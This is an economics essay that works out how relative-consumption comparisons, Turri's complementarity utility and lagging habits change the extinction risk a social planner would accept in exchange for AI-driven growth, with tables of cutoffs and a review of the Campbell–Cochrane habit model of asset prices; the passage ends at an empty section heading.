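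Growiec and Prettner reach a stronger conclusion in their study of p(doom). They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety and in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They call present efforts vastly insufficient. The right amount of investment depends on the constant in the utility function, as their cutoffs did. With AI growth of 10%, their planner with log utility would give up about 19% of consumption in every future year to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction. At curvature 2, the planner would give up 99.98%, whereas Jones's constant and discount rate give 29%. These percentages are new calculations from their assumptions. They still support some spending on safety when the constant changes, but not giving up almost all consumption.

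The effectiveness of safety research is as uncertain as the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Doing safety research first and then resuming development cuts this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. That result assumes safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to keep risk below a monthly limit without delaying development too long. If safety research is as productive as the project's judgments imply, the smallest loss to customers under such a policy is 4.1%. Gan reports the lost services and the risk separately and does not put a value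 on survival, so choosing between policies would still require a value for v.

### What comparison changes

The models of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones, and Growiec and Prettner all use ordinary CRRA utility, which includes neither habit nor comparison with others. The results below are new calculations that add comparison to these models.

If the $10 million is the value an individual places on their remaining life, the planner should divide it by 1−a, just as with v. At a = 0.5, this doubles the value of remaining life from 180 to 360 years of consumption. With R = 2, the best level of safety spending in Jones's main case then rises from 15.8% of GDP to 24.7% in the ratio form and 26.4% in the difference form.

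Most of this increase comes from the higher value of life. Lower curvature alone would raise the share to 16.8% in the ratio form and 18.0% in the difference form. With γ kept at 2, the smaller corrections of 25% and 75% suggested by the wage evidence would raise the share to about 18% and 22%.

Curvature matters much more for future spending. The table shows what happens when everyone becomes ten times richer. The assumptions are that the planner spends 1% of income on safety today when v is 6, that the risk and the effectiveness of spending stay the same, and that the value of remaining life rises in proportion to v. The first five rows use R = 2, and the rows with comparison use a = 0.5.

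| Utility function | γ | Planner's v today | Planner's v when ten times richer | Safety spending today | Safety spending when ten times richer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 2 | 6 | 69 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Ratio form | 1.5 | 6 | 23 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Ratio form | 1.5 | 12 | 42 | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Difference form | 1 | 6 | 8.3 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Difference form | 1 | 12 | 14.3 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
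| Either form, γ kept at 2 | 2 | 12 | 129 | 2.0% | 17.8% |

Comparison can therefore justify spending more on safety today but raising that spending more slowly later. In the ratio form with v starting at 12, the planner spends more on safety than a planner would without comparisons until everyone is about 3.7 times richer, and less after that. In the difference form, the switch happens when people are about twice as rich. People would reach these levels in 66 and 33 years at 2% growth, or in 13 and 7 years with AI growth of 10%.

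The form of comparison can also determine whether humanity survives in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. With their α = 1, β = 2 and 2% growth, the yearly risk eventually falls by 0.67% a year without comparisons and by 0.4% a year in the ratio form. Both declines are fast enough to make indefinite survival possible. In the difference form, γ is 1, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. At their discount rate of 2%, the chance that humanity is still alive roughly halves each time the elapsed time doubles. The planner accepts this because shared growth never stops adding utility, so people always have a reason to keep more of their consumption instead of giving it up for safety.

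That result holds only if R = 2 is the right starting point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe their γ of 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. If that estimate comes from how a whole country's saving responds to interest rates, it is already the planner's curvature. Comparison then does not threaten survival, because it only raises V, which lowers the yearly risk that the planner tolerates. If the estimate comes from gambles that people take alone, the planner's curvature at a = 0.5 would be 1.25 in the ratio form and 0.75 in the difference form.

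The OECD's estimates, which come mainly from differences between countries, suggest that wealth raises the value of life less than most of these models imply. If consumption rises in step with income, v grows by at most 0.1% for each 1% rise in consumption, so a tenfold rise would take v from 6 to at most about 7.6. If the same held as one society grew richer, higher incomes alone would do little to raise the share spent on safety. Most of any increase in that share would have to come from greater danger or better ways of reducing it.

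## Comparisons that matter more as people get richer

The ratio and difference forms both assume that the degree of positionality, a, stays the same however rich an economy becomes. Many writers on status have argued that it rises.

Some writers treat status as a luxury. Thorstein Veblen, whose 1899 book introduced the term "conspicuous consumption", described it as a habit of the affluent. The psychologist Abraham Maslow argued in 1943 that people attend to their standing only after meeting more basic needs. Turri adds that today's average household consumes as much as an affluent one did a century ago, so concern with status may have become common.

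Fred Hirsch (1976) and Robert Frank (2005) argued that relative standing increasingly limits well-being as goods become plentiful, because an economy can produce more cars for everyone but cannot raise everyone's status relative to everyone else.

### Evidence from rich and poor countries

Some of the clearest support comes from Ethiopia. Akay, Andersson and colleagues (2014), in *Positional Concerns among the Poor*, asked 260 residents of Addis Ababa to choose between imaginary societies. Their household income averaged about $3.80 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. In one choice, a person could earn 640 birr a month while their friends averaged 720, or 616 while their friends averaged 480. About three quarters chose the higher income, which implies an *a* below 0.1. The mean *a* across all the questions was 0.14, whereas a similar survey in Sweden found 0.59 to 0.71.

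Poor people might appear indifferent to status because they benefit when friends and relatives do well and can help them, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Akay and colleagues repeated the question for six reference groups, and the mean was 0.13 both for relatives and for everyone else in the city, most of whom would never help the respondent.

Corazzini, Esposito and Majorano (2012), in *Reign in hell or serve in heaven?*, surveyed 3,883 students in four rich and four poor countries. Students in the rich countries judged well-being in more relative terms, but absolute living standards mattered a great deal when basic needs were at stake. Treuter (2012), in the bachelor's thesis *Positionality in Uganda*, estimated *a* for income at about 0.07 in Kampala and 0.04 in a village. Weddings were about twice as positional as income, so questions about income may miss some of the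 ways poor people compete.

Other studies find that poor people care a lot about their relative standing. In *It Is Better to Be the Head of a Chicken*, Carlsson and Qin (2008) interviewed 210 farmers in Guizhou, the poorest province in China, about the income of an imagined grandchild. The mean a was 0.51 when choosing the higher income would leave the grandchild below the average, and 0.42 when the grandchild would be above it either way. A similar study of Vietnamese farmers found 0.28. Carlsson and Qin suggest that rapid growth and rising inequality made Chinese farmers more aware of how far they lagged behind city dwellers.

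In Europe, too, poorer people seem to care more about comparison. Clark and Senik (2009), in *Who Compares to Whom?*, used a survey in which about 19,000 workers in 18 countries rated, from 0 to 6, how important it was to them to compare their income with other people's. Ratings were higher in poorer countries and in poorer households, but doubling household income went with a rating only about 0.04 points lower. The ratings also do not measure a, because someone short of money may care more about both what an extra dollar buys and the standing it brings.

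The largest study also counts against the idea that a rises with income. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, analysed surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. A person's rank in the national income distribution was a better predictor of their life rating than their income was, and rank mattered more in lower-income countries. Moving from the bottom rank to the top was associated with a life rating about one point higher on a ten-point scale.

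That analysis controls for national conditions such as economic development and institutions. Without those controls, income also predicts well-being. People gain partly through better public services when a whole country gets richer, so the controls may remove some of the benefit of shared growth and make rank look more important. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also found that the effect of rank was over three times larger in the most materialistic countries, so differences between countries may reflect culture as much as income.

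Johansson-Stenman and Sterner judged in 2013 that the evidence was inconclusive but seemed to favour the view that a rises as people get richer. The 109-country study makes that judgement harder to defend. The luxury argument also fits poorly with the results from Addis Ababa, where richer households were, if anything, slightly less positional than poorer ones. The scarcity argument concerns whole societies, and testing it properly would require measuring a in the same society as it gets richer, which none of these studies did.

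### Why shared growth runs into a ceiling

Turri's utility function is a formal version of the argument from scarcity. It combines absolute consumption, c, and relative consumption, c/C, into a single quantity z:

z = [(1−a) × c^(−k) + a × (c/C)^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1−η)/η.

Utility is then a CRRA function of z, with curvature R. The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how easily absolute and relative consumption can substitute for each other. As η approaches 1, the function becomes the ratio form. When η is below 1, the two are complements, so extra absolute consumption adds less and less if relative consumption stays the same. If today's consumption is set to 1, a is today's degree of positionality.

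Taking c outside the brackets gives

z = c / [(1−a) + aC^k]^(1/k).

A person's own consumption is thus divided by an index of other people's consumption. In the ratio form the index is C^a, which rises by a per cent whenever C rises by 1%. Here it rises by

aC^k / [(1−a) + aC^k] per cent.

This is the new degree of positionality, which equals a today and approaches 1 as C grows. It depends on how rich the society is, not how rich the person is, so everyone in a society is equally positional.

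When everyone's consumption rises together, c = C and

z = [(1−a) × c^(−k) + a]^(−1/k).

Since k is positive, c^(−k) shrinks towards zero as c grows, and z approaches the finite value a^(−1/k). Even a planner with log utility therefore faces a ceiling, at ū + log(1/a)/k. The ceiling exists because c/C stays at 1 however rich everyone becomes, and absolute consumption cannot fully make up for that.

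For example, let η = 0.5 and a = 0.5, so that k = 1. One person's z is 2c/(1+C), which becomes 2c/(1+c) when everyone consumes the same amount. Doubling everyone's consumption raises z from 1 to 1.33, and a tenfold rise takes it to 1.82. z approaches 2 as everyone's consumption grows without limit. But if one person gets rich while everyone else stays at today's level, that person's z equals c, and their log utility has no upper bound.

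### The extinction risk worth accepting

Turri does not discuss extinction, so the cutoffs below are new calculations. They use log utility with η = 0.5 and a = 0.5, and again assume that comparison does not affect ū, the constant value of being alive.

Suppose first that consumption would stay at today's level without AI and become infinite with it. Utility is ū a year without AI and ū + log 2, or ū + 0.693, with it. The largest acceptable risk is therefore

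δ* = 0.693 / (ū + 0.693).

If the observed v of 6 is an individual's, ū is 6 and the cutoff is about 10%. A small shared gain is worth half as much as a private one, so if the observed v is already the planner's, ū is 3 and the cutoff is about 19%. With log utility and a constant a below 1, the cutoff would be 100%.

The cutoffs are lower if consumption would grow by 2% a year anyway. With Jones's net discount rate of 2%, they are as follows.

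| | Individual's v is 6 | Planner's v is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, a constant at 0.5 | 23.5% | 36% |
| 10% growth, a rising from 0.5 | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Infinite consumption, a constant at 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Infinite consumption, a rising from 0.5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |

When a rises, the cutoffs are close to the 4.9% and 7.1% that Jones found at γ = 2, although each person here has log utility. The planner's curvature is 1.5 today and rises towards 1/η = 2.

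Jones preferred a γ above 1 partly because he disliked what log utility implied about extinction. Complementarity gives similar cutoffs and rests on a claim about behaviour that researchers can test. It also widens the gap between private and shared gains. A person who would become infinitely rich while everyone else did not would accept any risk short of certain death, but a planner choosing for everyone would accept a risk of at most 19%.

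### Growth, working hours and inequality

When a rises over time, people save more than a planner would choose, as Arrow and Dasgupta's result implies. In the simple growth model with a constant return r on capital, Turri finds that, whatever the value of R, consumption eventually grows at r − ρ in the market but at only η(r − ρ) under a planner. With r = 5%, ρ = 1% and η = 0.5, these rates are 4% and 2%.

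The market also grows too fast in standard models where growth comes from inventions. Turri notes that a model by Liu, Mian and Sufi is an exception. In that model, growth can rise with the interest rate, so people's extra saving can slow growth by pushing interest rates down.

A consumption tax that rises over time could correct the excess saving. In Johansson-Stenman and Sterner's formula, if there is no tax today, the rate at a later date is the increase in *a* between now and then, divided by 1 minus the later *a*. In the example, *a* rises to 0.67 when people are twice as rich, which gives a tax of 50%, and to 0.91 when they are ten times as rich, which gives 450%. The government would return the revenue in equal payments.

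The hours people choose to work also diverge from the hours the planner would choose. With log utility, a 1% rise in everyone's wages lets each person buy 1% more per hour of work but makes each extra dollar worth 1% less to them, so they keep their hours the same. For the planner, the value of an extra dollar for everyone falls by more than 1%, so the planner takes part of the gain as leisure. If the burden of work rises with the square of hours, the planner eventually cuts hours by a third of a per cent for each 1% rise in wages. At 2% wage growth, the planner's hours would halve about every hundred years.

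When R is above 1, working hours in the market can also fall for decades before they level off. The decline in hours in rich countries since 1950 is therefore compatible with either path, and does not show that people take as much leisure as a planner would choose.

Comparisons also change the loss from inequality. Economists often measure this loss as the share of average consumption that a planner would give up to make everyone equal. Suppose half the population consumes 50% more than the average and the other half consumes 50% less. With log utility, however rich the society is, the planner would give up 13% if people made no comparisons and 25% in the ratio form with a = 0.5. In Turri's function with η = 0.5, the planner would give up 24% today, 63% when the society is ten times richer and 94% when it is a hundred times richer.

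In the example, inequality lowers average utility by the same amount at every level of income. As people get richer, the planner would give up more consumption to remove it because consumption that everyone shares has lost most of its value.

### How strong is the complementarity?

Turri assumes that η is below 1 and does not estimate it, but the surveys allow a rough check. Average income in the Addis Ababa sample was about a thirtieth of the American consumption level that Jones uses. If a is 0.5 in the United States and η is 0.5, then a should be only 0.03 in Addis Ababa, well below the measured 0.14. An η of about 0.65 would fit the measured value. The Guizhou farmers were also very poor, but their a was close to 0.5, which fits an η near 1, the ratio form.

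The table shows how much depends on this number. It uses log utility, an a of 0.5 today and no growth without AI.

| η | a at a thirtieth of today's consumption | a at ten times today's consumption | Largest possible rise in z | Cutoff for infinite consumption, individual's v is 6 | Cutoff for infinite consumption, planner's v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 2-fold | 10% | 19% |
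| 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 3.6-fold | 18% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 512-fold | 51% | 68% |
| 1 (ratio form) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Any η below 1 puts a ceiling on utility, but the cutoff ranges from 10% to nearly 70% across values of η that are hard to distinguish with surveys. If a is higher in poorer societies, as the European survey and the 109-country study may suggest, η would be above 1. Comparison would then matter less as people got richer, log utility would have no ceiling, and the planner would again accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

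Utility may have no ceiling even if a rises. If a rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and then stopped, each further doubling of everyone's consumption would still be worth a fifth as much as a doubling that one person enjoyed alone. With log utility, those gains would add up without limit. For utility to have a ceiling, a must approach 1 in societies far richer than any researchers have surveyed.

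## Habits that lag behind consumption: growth rates against levels

In the extinction cutoffs calculated so far, people's reference level rises as soon as everyone's consumption does, but habits take longer to form. A family that moves to a bigger house may enjoy the extra room for years before it feels ordinary. If consumption keeps growing, habits never catch up, so people living through fast growth always consume somewhat more than they are used to.

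### How the growth rate enters utility

Suppose the habit, X, moves towards consumption at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

yearly change in X = θ × (c − X).

At θ = 0.2, the habit closes a little under a fifth of the remaining gap with consumption each year, and half the gap in about three and a half years.

If consumption grows steadily at the rate g, then the habit eventually grows at g too, as Turri notes, so its yearly change is gX. Setting gX equal to θ(c − X) and dividing by θX gives

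c/X = 1 + g/θ.

With θ = 0.2, people consume 1.1 times what they are used to when growth is 2%, and 1.5 times when it is 10%. Gómez (2010), in *The welfare cost of external habits*, derives the same ratio for a general utility function that contains both the ratio and difference forms.

In the ratio form, utility depends on

c/X^a = c^(1−a) × (1 + g/θ)^a.

The first factor reflects how rich people are and the second how fast they are getting richer. In the difference form, the surplus is

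c − aX = c × [g + (1−a)θ] / (g + θ).

At a = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, the surplus is 55% of consumption under 2% growth and 67% under 10% growth. If θ is very large, the habit keeps pace with consumption and the growth rate drops out of both formulas.

The two forms differ most at a = 1. In the ratio form, utility from consumption then depends only on the growth rate, so two countries that have long grown at 2% have the same utility from consumption even if one is a hundred times richer. In the difference form, the surplus of consumption over habit is c × g/(g + θ), which rises with consumption. But if growth stops, the surplus shrinks to zero and log utility falls without limit.

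### What lagging habits were meant to explain

Constantinides (1990), in *Habit Formation*, used a lagging habit to address the equity premium puzzle. In his model, utility depends on a person's current consumption minus a weighted sum of their own past consumption. With ordinary CRRA utility, a single number, γ, determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption between years. Habit separates the two. Someone who loses a tenth of their wealth can cut their spending gradually and let their habit fall with it, which hurts less than losing a tenth of their consumption overnight.

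With γ = 1, a = 0.5, θ = 0.2 and 2% growth, a person whose habit is fixed has a risk aversion of 1.8 towards sudden changes in consumption, but the curvature for steady growth is only 1. This difference matters for a planner who wants to know how fast the benefits of growth shrink. The share-price evidence for the model is also weaker than it first seemed. *Does Intrinsic Habit Formation Actually Resolve the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Chapman, 2002) found that consumption growth behaved very differently before and after 1948, and that the model's explanatory power comes from the earlier data.

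Christopher Carroll, Jody Overland and David Weil brought the lagging habit into growth theory to explain why countries that grow fast also save a lot. They used the ratio form, with X in place of C and the equation for X given above. Evidence suggests that growth mostly comes first, which is hard to explain with standard models, because people who expect to be richer later should save less now. Their 2000 paper, *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation*, shows that faster growth can raise saving if people have habits. When income growth speeds up, people are still used to a modest standard of living, so they can enjoy a small rise in spending and save the rest. They also have a reason to save because spending more now would raise the standard they apply later.

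Evidence of habit in households is mixed. Carroll and Weil found that households with predictably faster income growth save more, and argued that habit might explain this. But Dynan (2000), in *Habit Formation in Consumer Preferences*, found no sign of habit in American households' yearly spending on food, or in several broader measures of their spending.

Carroll, Overland and Weil (1997), in *Comparison Utility in a Growth Model*, studied what happens when an economy suddenly loses some of its capital. In their model without habits, people cut consumption in proportion to the loss, and the saving rate does not change. When people compare their consumption with a reference level that lags behind it, saving and growth fall for a while. This happens whether the reference is based on their own past consumption or on other people's, but the initial fall is larger when it is based on their own.

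Other economists later questioned whether the consumption path in these models was optimal. When R is above 1 and a is below 1, the utility function is not jointly concave in consumption and habit, so a path that satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum might be the best, the worst or neither. Bambi and Gozzi (2020), in *Internal habits formation and optimality*, proved that the path Carroll, Overland and Weil found is the only optimal one.

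A separate dispute concerned a related model by Chen, who claimed in 2007 that an economy with habits could have two different steady growth paths. *Habit formation and multiplicity of balanced growth path* (Hiraguchi, 2007) traced the claim to an incorrect calculation, and *Multiple BGPs in a Growth Model with Habit Persistence* (Toche, 2009) also showed that there is only one such path.

### Four paths of consumption

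The table shows how much better or worse off people are than if consumption had kept growing at 2% a year. They have log utility and care only about consumption relative to habit, so u = ū + log(c/X). The figures are new calculations with θ = 0.2.

| Path of consumption | At once | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles once, then grows at 2% | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
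| Grows at 10% for ever | 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grows at 10% for ten years, then at 2% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Stops growing | 0 | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

A one-time doubling of consumption feels as good at first as it would under ordinary log utility, but most of the benefit is gone within five years. If the planner discounts future utility at 2% a year, the doubling is worth 7% of what it would be worth to people who never got used to it.

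Permanently faster growth, by contrast, adds nothing on the first day. The gain builds up as consumption pulls ahead of habit. It eventually reaches 0.31, the same gain a person would get from 36% more consumption if their habit stayed the same.

A ten-year boom leaves people 2.2 times richer than they would otherwise have been, but about a decade later they are hardly better off for it. When growth stops, they become worse off even though their consumption never falls.

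If people's well-being depends on both the level of consumption and its growth rate, a slowdown in growth can cancel the benefit of being richer, as Arrow and Dasgupta describe. In the ratio form with log utility, a = 0.5 and θ = 0.2, a slowdown from 2% to 1% growth eventually cancels the benefit of about 5% more consumption.

Jones's simple model, where all the growth arrives at once and then stops, resembles the first path. The ratio c/X jumps and falls back to 1, so the growth-rate effect has no lasting value. For people who care only about c/X, a small permanent rise in consumption is worth r/(r + θ) of its value under ordinary log utility, or one eleventh at a discount rate of 2%. With v at 6, the highest yearly extinction risk at which the planner would switch the AI on falls from 1.7% to 0.15%.

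### The extinction risk worth accepting

In Jones's second model, growth continues, so consumption stays above a habit that lags behind it. The cutoffs below are new calculations that add such a habit to the model and keep his 2% net discount rate.

Suppose again that people have log utility and care only about c/X, and that the observed v of 6 holds the habit fixed. Today's utility is then 6. Raising growth from 2% to 10% for ever eventually adds log(1.5/1.1), or 0.31. If people received this gain at once, the largest acceptable risk would be

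δ* = 0.31 / (6 + 0.31) = 4.9%.

Because the gain takes years to build up, the cutoff is a little lower, at 4.6%. Under ordinary log utility it is 36%.

The result depends on how fast people adapt. The value of 0.2 for the adaptation speed, θ, comes from Carroll, Overland and Weil's 1997 study. Gómez reports this value, treats it as a starting point and tries speeds from 0 to 4. The cutoffs in the next table allow for the delay in adapting.

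| θ | Years for the habit to close half the gap | c/X at 2% growth | c/X at 10% growth | Eventual gain in utility | Cutoff for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0.31 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.2% |

Even if people take 14 years to get halfway used to a new standard of living, the planner accepts less than a third of the risk that ordinary log utility would justify.

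Curvature dominates Jones's results but matters much less here. At θ = 0.2, the cutoff falls from 4.6% when R = 1 to 4.0% when R = 2 and 3.5% when R = 3, while Jones's falls from 36% to 4.9% and 1.9%. With a lagging habit, c/X rises only from 1.1 to 1.5, so the rate at which marginal utility falls makes little difference. At R = 3, the planner would accept more risk for people who care only about relative consumption than Jones's planner would for people who make no comparisons.

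These results hold only when a is close to 1. In the ratio form with log utility and a = 0.5, the cutoff is 25% with a lagging habit and 23.5% with a reference that adjusts at once. At a = 0.9, the cutoffs are 9.8% and 6.2%. In the difference form with γ = 1 and a = 0.5, the cutoff with a lagging habit is 26%. When people care equally about absolute and relative consumption, continued growth in the level of consumption matters far more to the planner than the temporary lead over habit.

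Whether people foresee the effect of their spending on their future habit matters even more than the speed of adaptation. The cutoff of 4.6% applies if they ignore this effect when they decide how much to pay for safety. Suppose instead that they foresee it, discount the future at 2% and care only about c/X. An extra dollar of spending is then worth only a twelfth of its immediate benefit to them. For v to be 6, today's utility must be 0.5 instead of 6. Faster growth still adds the same amount of utility, so the cutoff rises to 37%, almost exactly the result for ordinary log utility.

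The distinction hardly affects saving. Gómez compares an economy where people take their future habit into account with one where the habit comes from everyone's average past consumption and nobody takes it into account. After both lose a tenth of their capital, the second is worse off by only about 0.001% of consumption. In the difference form, he finds no loss. Saving behaviour is therefore little help in deciding whether a planner should accept a 5% or a 37% risk of extinction. Evidence on how well people foresee their own adaptation would narrow that range more than a better estimate of θ.

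### Whether 10% growth could last

How long fast growth lasts is especially important when habits lag behind consumption, because people who care only about c/X stop gaining soon after that growth ends. Jones notes that in a standard model where growth comes from new ideas, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as before. AI systems that do research might make that possible, but their numbers would have to keep growing at that pace to sustain 10% growth.

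A century of 10% growth would make people 22,000 times richer, so permanent growth at that rate is best treated as an upper limit. The next table gives cutoffs for growth that is fast for a fixed time and then returns to 2%, with θ = 0.2 and v = 6 measured with the habit fixed.

| Years of 10% growth | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Cutoff when only c/X matters | Cutoff with ordinary log utility |
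|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 | 20 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | 3.0% | 27% |
| For ever | No limit | 4.6% | 36% |

Growth might also end altogether if the economy reached a physical limit. If nobody could ever consume more than 55 times today's average, AI would bring people to that limit in 40 years, and ordinary growth would take 200. In the 160 years between, people without AI would still be getting richer, with their consumption staying ahead of their habits, while people with AI would have got used to the maximum. The cutoff is then 2.0% if only c/X matters and 20% under ordinary log utility.

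The extinction risk may last as long as the growth does. Growiec and Prettner study a risk that rises with consumption. Faster AI growth makes their planner accept noticeably more risk only if the curvature of utility is about 1 or below. Habit can make even a planner with log utility cautious. If 10% growth carried a constant yearly risk for as long as it continued, that planner would accept a risk of about 0.75% a year without habits, but only about 0.1% if people cared only about consumption relative to habit (c/X).

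### Whether welfare should count adaptation

The case for counting adaptation rests largely on surveys of life satisfaction. Arrow and Dasgupta cite findings that average satisfaction in several European countries has stayed roughly constant since 1973, while real incomes have risen sharply. The economist Richard Easterlin, who first noticed this pattern in 1974, later suggested that people's aspirations rise with their income. A purely relative habit fits this account well, since steady growth keeps c/X constant.

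Another possible cause of flat survey answers is that people come to expect more before they call themselves satisfied, even if their lives have improved. Adaptation would then change their answers but not their well-being, so a planner should not subtract it from the benefits of growth. Arrow and Dasgupta also warn that several unrelated factors would have to combine rather precisely to keep reported happiness constant, and that the data may not be comparable.

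Full adaptation has an implication that is hard to accept. Once habits had adjusted, a planner who counted only c/X would be indifferent between today's standard of living and a tenth of it, as long as both grew at 2%. Most people would presumably refuse such a cut, but the model also predicts this, because someone used to today's standard would suffer badly during the years of adjustment. A fairer test would compare people who had each known only one of the two standards.

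If adaptation is real, slowing it would be another way to make people better off. Economists usually take preferences as given, but Arrow and Dasgupta mention Richard Layard's argument that education could weaken the effect of comparisons on well-being. If something similar could halve the speed at which people get used to what they have, from θ = 0.2 to 0.1, it would eventually add 0.09 to utility at 2% growth. This is more than a quarter of the gain from permanent 10% growth, without any risk of extinction.

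The planner also has to choose a standard for people not yet born, who have no past consumption. If they grow up used to whatever surrounds them, a rich world gives them no lasting advantage over a poor one, and they benefit only from growth during their own lives. If the planner instead judges every generation by what people are used to today, X stays fixed, each rise in consumption counts in full, and the cutoff for permanent 10% growth returns to 36%.

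## Surplus consumption and changing risk aversion

In recessions, share prices fall further than expected dividends do, and returns on shares over the following years tend to be high. A utility function with constant risk aversion does not explain this pattern. Campbell and Cochrane (1999), in *By Force of Habit*, explain it with a habit that lags behind consumption. In a recession people consume only slightly more than they are used to, so even a small further loss would hurt, and they hold risky assets only if the expected return is high.

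The model uses the difference form, with a habit X in place of others' current consumption:

u = (c − X)^(1−γ) / (1−γ).

The habit is external and depends on everyone's past consumption. The surplus consumption ratio is the share of consumption that lies above habit:

S = (c − X)/c.

S replaces 1−a in the earlier formula for individual risk aversion, so R = γ/S. Unlike 1−a, S falls in recessions and rises in booms, so R is higher in recessions than in booms. In *The Habit Habit*, a talk about the model, Cochrane (2016) illustrates the pain of falling back towards a habit by quoting "I'd sooner die than fly commercial again," a remark he overheard at a cocktail party.

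### How S responds to surprises

Campbell and Cochrane specify how S moves, which then determines the habit:

log S next period = (1−φ) log S̄ + φ log S + λ(S) × (growth in average consumption − g).

S̄ is the normal value of S, φ is the persistence of S, and g is average growth. If consumption always grows at g, S settles at S̄ and habit grows as fast as consumption. If growth is lower than g, S falls by an amount that depends on the sensitivity function λ(S).

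They chose the shape of λ to meet three conditions. First, the interest rate on safe assets must be constant, because actual real rates vary little and are not closely tied to the business cycle. Second, when S is at its normal value, a change in consumption must not affect habit immediately, since people take time to get used to things. Third, the same must hold near the normal value, which also ensures that habit never moves in the opposite direction from consumption.

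The first condition explains why λ must be larger when S is low. With ρ for the rate at which people discount future utility and σ_c for the standard deviation of consumption growth, the interest rate is

ρ + γg − γ(1−φ) log(S/S̄) − ½γ²σ_c²(1+λ)².

In a recession log(S/S̄) is negative, so the third term pushes the rate up. People expect better times and want to borrow against them. The last term pushes the rate down, because people who are close to their habit save in case things get worse. For the two to cancel, the desire to save must be stronger in recessions, so λ must rise as S falls. The function that meets all three conditions is

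λ(S) = (1/S̄) × √(1 − 2 log(S/S̄)) − 1, with S̄ = σ_c × √(γ/(1−φ)).

λ is zero when S is above the value at which this expression reaches zero. The interest rate is then ρ + γg − γ(1−φ)/2, whatever the state of the economy.

λ also determines how well investors must be paid for taking risks. The Sharpe ratio is an asset's average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The highest Sharpe ratio available in the model is about γσ_c(1+λ), which rises in recessions because λ does.

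### Risk aversion of 35 from an exponent of 2

Campbell and Cochrane took average consumption growth of 1.89% a year and its standard deviation of 1.50% from American data for 1947–95. They set φ at 0.87 a year to match how slowly the ratio of share prices to dividends returns to normal. This means S takes about five years to close half of any gap from its long-run level. They set γ at 2.00 to match the Sharpe ratio of American shares.

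The model uses monthly values of 0.43% for σ_c and 0.9885 for φ. Putting these into the formula for S̄ gives 0.057, the value Campbell and Cochrane report. In normal times, habit is therefore about 94% of consumption. The table shows R and λ at S̄, at the upper limit for S, and at two lower values chosen for illustration.

| S | Habit as a share of consumption | Individual risk aversion R | Sensitivity λ |
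|---|---|---|---|
| 0.094 (upper limit) | 91% | 21 | 0 |
| 0.057 (normal) | 94% | 35 | 16.5 |
| 0.03 | 97% | 67 | 25.5 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 200 | 36 |

Aversion to gambles with wealth is even higher, at about 80 in normal times. This is because a windfall moves people further above their habit and reduces their need for precautionary saving, so their consumption at first rises by a larger percentage than their wealth.

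Cochrane concedes that the model does not solve the equity premium puzzle in its strict form, which requires a solution with low risk aversion. But it avoids a second problem. With ordinary CRRA utility, Campbell and Cochrane calculate that risk aversion would have to be at least 41 to explain the Sharpe ratio. People would then be so reluctant to wait for higher consumption that the safe interest rate would exceed 90% a year, unless they valued future utility more than present utility. In the habit model, average growth affects the interest rate only through γg. If an economy always grows one percentage point faster, its interest rate is two points higher, instead of 41 points higher as with CRRA utility.

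### What the model explains about share prices

The table compares the model with American data for 1947–95. Campbell and Cochrane chose γ to match the ratio of the first row to the second, but did not fit any of the figures individually.

| | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return on shares above the safe rate | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Standard deviation of that return | 15.2% | 15.7% |
| Average ratio of price to dividends | 18 | 25 |
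| Standard deviation of the log of that ratio | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Variation in next year's excess return that the ratio explains | 13% | 18% |
| Variation in excess returns over seven years that it explains | 55% | 65% |

When Campbell and Cochrane fed a century of actual consumption data into the model, it reproduced the boom in share prices in the 1920s and their decline in the 1970s. It failed in the early 1990s, when slow consumption growth implied that prices would fall but they rose. Cochrane later found that consumption relative to its past average fell along with share prices during the 2008 financial crisis.

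Some of this success is by design, since Cochrane says that he and Campbell reverse-engineered the model to make returns predictable and prices volatile. One flaw he lists is that consumption is the only source of shocks in the basic version, so bad news about dividends always comes with a rise in the return investors require. The two are essentially uncorrelated in the data. He adds that few people have tested the model formally.

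Bansal, Kiku and Yaron (2012), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Long-Run Risks Model for Asset Prices*, find that past consumption growth explains over 40% of the variation in the future price-dividend ratio in the habit model, but does not predict the ratio in the data. They favour a rival model, in which investors fear bad news about long-run growth. Cochrane replies that such news is hard to find in consumption data.

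### Do households behave this way?

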